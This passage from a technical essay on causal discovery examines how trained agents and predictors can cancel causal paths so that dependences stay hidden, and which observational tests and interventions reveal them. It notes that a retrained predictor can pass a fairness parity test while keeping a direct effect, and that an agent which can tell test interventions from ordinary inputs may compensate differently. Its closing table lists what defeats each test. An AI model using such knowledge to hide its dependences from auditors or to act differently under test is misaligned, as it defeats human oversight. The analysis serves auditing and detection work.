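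The results also depend on the distribution from which the coefficients are drawn. Uhler and colleagues note that all the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a normal distribution centred there would produce more violations than a uniform one, and a distribution concentrated near −1 and 1 would produce fewer. Designers of test problems for search algorithms sometimes standardise the variables, because otherwise the variances reveal the causal order. Kugler and colleagues find that standardising confines the coefficients to a smaller region, closer to the violations.

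Training changes the distribution much more, because it can concentrate the coefficients around one surface. The following calculation for the triangle is original. Under uniform coefficients, cov(X, Y) = b + ac is within 0.02 of zero about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that training rewards a steady Y, and that estimation error makes the total effect vary between training runs with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, as expected from about 10,000 training cases in the earlier model. The covariance is then within 0.02 of zero about 95% of the time.

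| Covariance closer to zero than | Uniform coefficients | Trained coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 68% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 8% |

Both columns fall to zero as the limit shrinks, consistent with the measure-zero argument, but the density at exact cancellation is about 80 times as high for the trained coefficients. A small penalty on the agent's actions does not change the comparison much. If the penalty shifts the average remaining effect to 0.01, the covariance is still within 0.02 of zero in about 84% of runs. But if training does not reward a steady Y, this calculation gives no reason to expect the coefficients to gather around b = −ac.

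More data may not help the observer if the developer also gets more. Robins and colleagues report that search procedures converge on the truth for any smooth probability distribution over models that stays fixed as the sample grows. If the distribution changes with the sample size, convergence depends on how it changes, and this can happen with trained agents. In the earlier model, an observer whose sample is as large as the agent's training set detects the remaining dependence in about 17% of runs, whether both have ten thousand cases or ten billion. The rate stays the same because the dependence shrinks as fast as the observer's ability to detect it improves.

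Training that removes the covariance between X and Y does not hide the other relationships in the triangle. When b = −ac, the expressions for the remaining five independences become a, c, a(1 + c²), −ac and c, which are zero only if a or c is zero. If a and c are still uniform between −1 and 1, the direct effect −ac is within 0.02 of zero in only about 10% of cases. Its typical size is 0.19, which an analyst who also records M can detect with a few hundred observations.

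## Which tests and interventions reveal a hidden dependence

Some violations of faithfulness leave evidence in the data. Finding the others requires changing an input, an intermediate variable, the environment or the training.

### What the data alone can show

Zhang and Spirtes call a violation detectable if no causal graph is faithful to the distribution, since the data then show that the assumption has failed. If some other graph is faithful to the distribution, the violation is undetectable. The balanced triangle is undetectable because the collider graph X→M←Y fits it perfectly, although an analyst who knows the order of the variables can rule that graph out. With a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, for example, the triangle produces the same data as these equations, in which X has variance 1 as before:

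Y = noise with variance 1.64

M = 0.5X + 0.49Y + noise with variance 0.61

Both models give M a variance of 1.25 and Y a variance of 1.64. In both, the covariance is 0.5 between X and M, 0.8 between M and Y, and zero between X and Y. Variances and covariances fully describe normally distributed variables with mean zero, so no amount of data on X, M and Y can distinguish the two models.

The match depends on the noise being normally distributed. If the noise in M or Y has another distribution, the leftover noise in the collider's equation for M is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. An analyst who assumes linear equations can then reject the collider graph.

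Recording a second outcome can also reveal a hidden dependence. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, describe a model in which X directly affects two outcomes and M cancels both effects. Taken alone, the data on X, M and either outcome suggest that the outcome causes M. If both outcomes caused M, holding M constant would make them dependent. But they are independent when X and M are held constant, because X and M are their only common causes. No graph is faithful to this combination of results, so the violation is detectable. An agent that steadies several outcomes with one slightly noisy action has this structure.

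Cancellation is also detectable when X has no direct arrow to Y and two intermediate variables carry opposite effects. X and Y are then independent whether or not the analyst holds both intermediates constant. Under faithfulness, each intermediate would have to be a collider to explain the independence without conditioning, but a non-collider to explain the independence with conditioning. The parity example contains a similar conflict if the analyst has recorded the second coin.

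When an agent's action is a function of the state, whether the faithfulness violation is detectable in Zhang and Spirtes's sense depends on the policy. If each state has its own action, the next state is independent of the action given the state, and of the state given the action, yet it depends on both. No graph is faithful to that pattern, so the violation is detectable. If several states share an action, as when a thermostat turns on the heating at every temperature below 18 degrees, only the independence given the state remains. A graph in which the action has no effect is faithful to that pattern, so the violation is undetectable. In both cases, the analyst can see that the action never varies within a state, so its independence from the next state given the state is little evidence that it has no effect.

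Detecting a violation does not identify the true graph. In both of Jahn and colleagues' examples, a different graph with its own finely tuned cancellation could have produced the same distribution.

### A search method that allows cancelling paths

Jahn and colleagues propose m-conservative PC, a version of the PC algorithm that limits false claims of dependence under a much weaker assumption than faithfulness. It applies to linear models with normal noise and no hidden common causes.

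When an arrow joins two variables, holding all the others constant blocks every indirect causal route between them but opens paths through their common effects. The arrow passes the condition if these paths do not exactly cancel the arrow's effect. The assumption requires that fewer than m of the arrows starting from any one variable fail, so at m = 1 every arrow must pass.

The balanced triangle satisfies this assumption even at m = 1. X and Y have no common effect, so nothing can cancel the arrow between them once the analyst holds M constant. The only cancellation that m = 1 rules out in a triangle is a = bc, where the path through Y hides the arrow from X to M. At m = 2, the assumption cannot fail in a triangle, because the two arrows into Y always pass.

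The algorithm first links every pair of variables that remain dependent when it holds all the others constant. It then tests each pair again, holding constant in turn each subset of the variables within m links of either variable. If any of these tests finds independence, the algorithm leaves out the edge between the two variables in the final graph. Where the tests conflict about whether a variable is a collider, the algorithm marks the directions as ambiguous.

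Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p

Here Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level, and p is the chance that the first step misses a link. With Δ = 3, α = 0.1 and a negligible p, the limit is 40%. A graph contains a false discovery if it implies a dependence that the true graph rules out.

Under this definition, the algorithm makes no false discoveries on the balanced triangle, even though its output is wrong. Given unlimited data, it finds that X and Y are independent, deletes the edge between them and returns X→M←Y with no ambiguity. This output omits the effect of X on Y and reverses the arrow between M and Y. Neither error counts as a false discovery, because the true graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and so rules out no dependence. The guarantee covers only invented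 connections, so an analyst can still miss a hidden dependence.

Jahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random models with ten variables to see how often the assumption fails in finite samples. Apparent violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common, while violations of the new assumption at m = 2 were rare. But they ran the algorithm only with m = 1, which requires the stronger version of the assumption.

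In simulations of three models with built-in cancellations, the method kept false discoveries close to zero, while PC and two other standard algorithms made errors. With two balanced outcomes, for instance, PC adds a false edge between the outcomes. It deletes the edges from X to the outcomes early, so it never tests whether the outcomes are independent given X and M.

The physical test used 10,000 measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. The data covered five settings and six sensor readings, some related non-linearly. The method performed about as well as the standard algorithms overall but left the direction of many causal links ambiguous. Intervening on two variables would resolve most of them.

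The method also becomes slow as graphs grow. A typical run took 0.16 seconds with ten variables and an average of three neighbours each, but none of ten runs finished within five minutes with 25 variables and an average of five neighbours. The method is far too slow for a neural network with thousands of components.

### Setting X and holding M fixed

Experiments can distinguish the balanced triangle from the collider graph that fits its data. The table shows the average change in Y for the same coefficients as before.

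| Experiment | Change in Y | Change implied by the collider graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise M by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Raise X by 1 with M held fixed | −0.4 | 0 |

Setting M shows that the collider graph is wrong, but only the joint experiment shows that X affects Y directly. About 50 runs are enough if the experimenter sets X to −1 in half of them and to 1 in the other half.

Setting X alone is more useful when the cancellation is incomplete, because an experimenter can move X further than it normally varies. With b = −0.39, the total effect is 0.01, and detecting it takes about 129,000 runs with settings of −1 and 1, but about 1,300 with settings of −10 and 10. If the cancellation is exact and the model is linear, no setting of X alone reveals the dependence. In a non-linear agent, extreme settings may stop the effects from cancelling, but may also trigger behaviour that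 never occurs on ordinary inputs.

The experimenter doesn't have to find every intermediate variable. Suppose a third route, through a variable nobody has recorded, also carries part of the effect, and training has balanced the total:

direct effect + effect through M + effect through the unrecorded variable = 0

Holding M fixed removes the middle term, which is the effect through M. The other two terms then add up to the negative of that effect, so Y responds to X whenever M normally carries any of the effect. This response reveals a hidden dependence, but it no longer measures the direct effect alone.

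*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) builds a complete search procedure from such experiments. The procedure first sets each variable separately and records which others change. In the triangle, setting X changes M and setting M changes Y, so the procedure infers that X is an indirect cause of Y and keeps a direct arrow from X to Y as a possibility. It then sets X while holding M fixed. Y still changes, which confirms the direct arrow.

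The procedure assumes that if a single arrow is the only route from one variable to another, setting the first changes the second. This includes cases where the experimenter has blocked all other routes. In a linear model, the finite-sample version requires only that every arrow have a strength of at least λ, so products and sums of coefficients no longer matter.

This excludes much less of parameter space. With coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.01, about 3% of triangles have an arrow that is too weak, while about 6% violate λ-strong-faithfulness. For the ten-variable graph with eight parallel routes, about 15% of coefficient draws include an arrow that is too weak, while over 99.9% violate λ-strong-faithfulness. These comparisons are approximate because the two conditions measure strength differently. In a tree with 100 variables there is little or no improvement, because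 63% of draws include an arrow that is too weak.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the procedure on random graphs with ten variables and 25 arrows, and counted the corrections each result needed. In the test meant to represent cancelling paths, two methods that rely on independence tests needed about 15 to 19 corrections. The new procedure needed about six when each intervention shifted a variable by five standard deviations of its noise, and four or five when the shift was ten standard deviations.

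That test is weak evidence about cancellation, though. All coefficients were between −0.1 and 0.1, so a two-arrow route had a strength of at most 0.01 and could rarely offset a direct arrow. The other methods probably failed mainly because the arrows were too weak to detect in 1,000 observations, a problem that large interventions overcome. The new procedure could also trigger extra experiments that the other methods did not get.

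It also requires the experimenter to cut variables off from their normal causes, often several at once. To confirm that no direct arrow connects the ends of the eight parallel routes, the experimenter must hold all eight intermediates fixed. A milder intervention that only nudges M leaves M responding to X, so the balance remains. Mazaheri and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes.

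The procedure also misses some dependences that observation can reveal. In the parity example with fair coins, setting either coin alone does not change the distribution of Y, so the procedure never moves on to a joint experiment. For a software agent, one remedy is to rerun the same case with the same random numbers and a different X. This reveals the dependence in the parity example, because Y flips every time, but not in the balanced triangle, where Y stays the same in each case.

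A developer can usually set an agent's inputs and can hold internal variables fixed by patching, but an outside analyst may have no access to M.

### Freezing the policy or retraining it

An experimenter who cannot hold M fixed may still be able to change the environment. For example, the earlier agent observes X and responds with strength k to keep Y steady, with an action penalty of 0.01. It trains in an environment where the direct effect of X on Y is 1, and the experimenter then raises that effect to 1.5.

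| Situation | Agent's response k | Total effect of X on Y | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.990 | 0.0099 | about 80,000 |
| New environment, frozen policy | 0.990 | 0.51 | about 40 |
| New environment, retrained policy | 1.485 | 0.015 | about 36,000 |

A frozen policy still offsets an effect of 1 in the new environment, so the cancellation breaks, which reveals the dependence. Retraining restores the cancellation, which helps explain why the dependence was hidden. A coincidental cancellation would also break in the new environment, but there would be no reason to expect retraining to restore it.

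Retraining the agent in several environments with different direct effects gives stronger evidence. If k rises almost one for one with the direct effect, training is holding Y steady. If the agent were only maximising the average of Y, k would stay at zero in every environment.

The same comparison works for the adversarially trained predictor, whose score was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. In the original population, the protected variable r raises u by 1, so its effect through u cancels its direct effect on the score. In a population where r raises u by 1.5, the frozen predictor would give the two groups average scores that differ by 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.3. Retraining with the adversary would tend to remove this gap. A company that retrains before entering each new market could therefore pass the same parity test in each one without removing the direct effect.

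*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. If someone converted a thermostat's heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process that produces it is.

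Their graphs pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. Mechanism variables play a similar role to the extra variables in Weinberger's augmented graphs. An experimenter can change a mechanism before the agent settles on a policy, as in retraining, or change an ordinary variable after the policy is frozen. An arrow from an environmental mechanism to the agent's decision rule means that the rule adapts to that mechanism.

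In their main example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. If the probability of cheese on the right only falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still better, so the mouse keeps going right. To reveal that the mouse adapts, a change in the environment must therefore be large enough to alter the best policy.

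Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by fixing every variable except two, varying one of the two and checking whether the other responds. This method doesn't need to assume faithfulness, because with everything else fixed, no second route can offset the first. It finds the direct effect in the balanced triangle, and the dependence in the parity example because it fixes the second coin. But the number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with two values each could require 5,120 combinations of settings, and each combination needs enough runs to estimate a distribution.

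The method can also separate what an agent values from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to how slippery the ice is. The same kind of test on a trained agent could show whether training rewards a steady Y for itself or because Y affects something else. But if the analyst leaves out the variable that the agent values, the method may label that variable's causes as the goal.

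### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

How an agent adapts also reveals information about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, for "almost all" decision problems of a certain type, the agent's optimal policies across a wide range of changed environments determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's reward. The theorem applies to tasks such as prediction, where the decision does not affect the environment, so it does not cover agents that control Y themselves.

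The proof finds the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent guesses whether a hidden Y is 0 or 1 and scores 1 for a correct guess. An experimenter sets X to 0 with probability q, and otherwise forces Y to be 0. When q is small, 0 is the better guess. If the agent switches to guessing 1 at q = 0.625, the two guesses must be equally good there, so with X set to 0, guessing 1 has an advantage of

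0.375/0.625 = 0.6

This means that Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 0. Repeating the procedure with X set to 1 shows whether X influences Y. If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak arrows.

"Almost all" has the same meaning here as in the defence of faithfulness. The exceptions have measure zero, and Richens and Everitt point out that an environment drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The proof also relies on Meek's theorem that almost all distributions are faithful. The assumption of a smooth distribution may not hold if another optimizer has shaped the environment.

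The balanced triangle alone is not a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose one system uses M to keep Y steady, and a second agent predicts Y. The changed environments in the theorem include ones where an experimenter sets M. In those, X affects Y, and the agent must account for this to predict Y well.

The danger is greater when M is not on the list of variables. The theorem requires the list to include every common cause but not every intermediate variable, so a list of only X and Y may satisfy it. Suppose the stabilising system has to remove X's average effect on Y, but the strength of its action varies from case to case. X then affects only the spread of Y. Richens and Everitt give an example of this form as an exception to their theorem, because changing X never changes the best decision. Such an environment would almost never arise by chance, but a requirement to keep the average of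 Y constant produces it directly.

The problem is milder when the stabilising system doesn't fully cancel X's effect on Y. If it leaves a total effect of 0.0099, ignoring X adds only about 0.0001 to a predictor's average squared error. With the stabiliser switched off and a direct effect of 1, ignoring X would add 1. A predictor that performs well only while the stabiliser is working may therefore not have learned that X affects Y.

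The theorem also assumes that each change to the environment leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the stabilising system retrains after every change, its response to X changes too. The predictor's choices then come from different environments, and combining them as if they came from one could give the wrong graph. The assumption is reasonable for environments that nobody tuned, and for tuned ones where the experimenter can switch off or freeze the stabilising system.

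### What defeats each test

Compensation stays hidden if it survives the change that a test makes.

| Test | When the dependence can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Independence tests on recorded data | Another graph fits equally well, or the sample is too small |
| Setting X alone | The routes balance, or opposite effects in different cases offset each other |
| Setting X with M held fixed | M carries none of the effect, or another route adjusts once M stops moving |
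| Changing the environment with the policy frozen | The agent corrects errors by feedback, or the change affects every route in proportion |
| Recovering a model from optimal policies | No change disables the stabiliser, or the stabiliser readapts after each one |

Feedback is the most important exception for frozen policies. Kennaway's controller didn't need information about how strongly the disturbance affected the temperature, so making that effect 50% stronger would leave the temperature almost as steady. A language model that detects and corrects its mistakes within a task could behave the same way, even though its weights are frozen. To reveal the dependence in such systems, the experimenter has to hold the corrective action fixed so that the outcome follows the disturbance.

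A change to the environment reveals the hidden dependence only if it also alters the balance between the routes. If the direct effect b and the effect c of M on Y both double, the total effect b + ac is still zero. Changing only one of them makes the total effect nonzero.

All of the experiments assume that the system responds to a value in the same way whether an experimenter sets it or it arises naturally. An agent that can tell the difference may compensate in one case but not the other. Making the test conditions resemble ordinary use reduces this risk, but it limits how far the experimenter can move X, and smaller changes require more runs.
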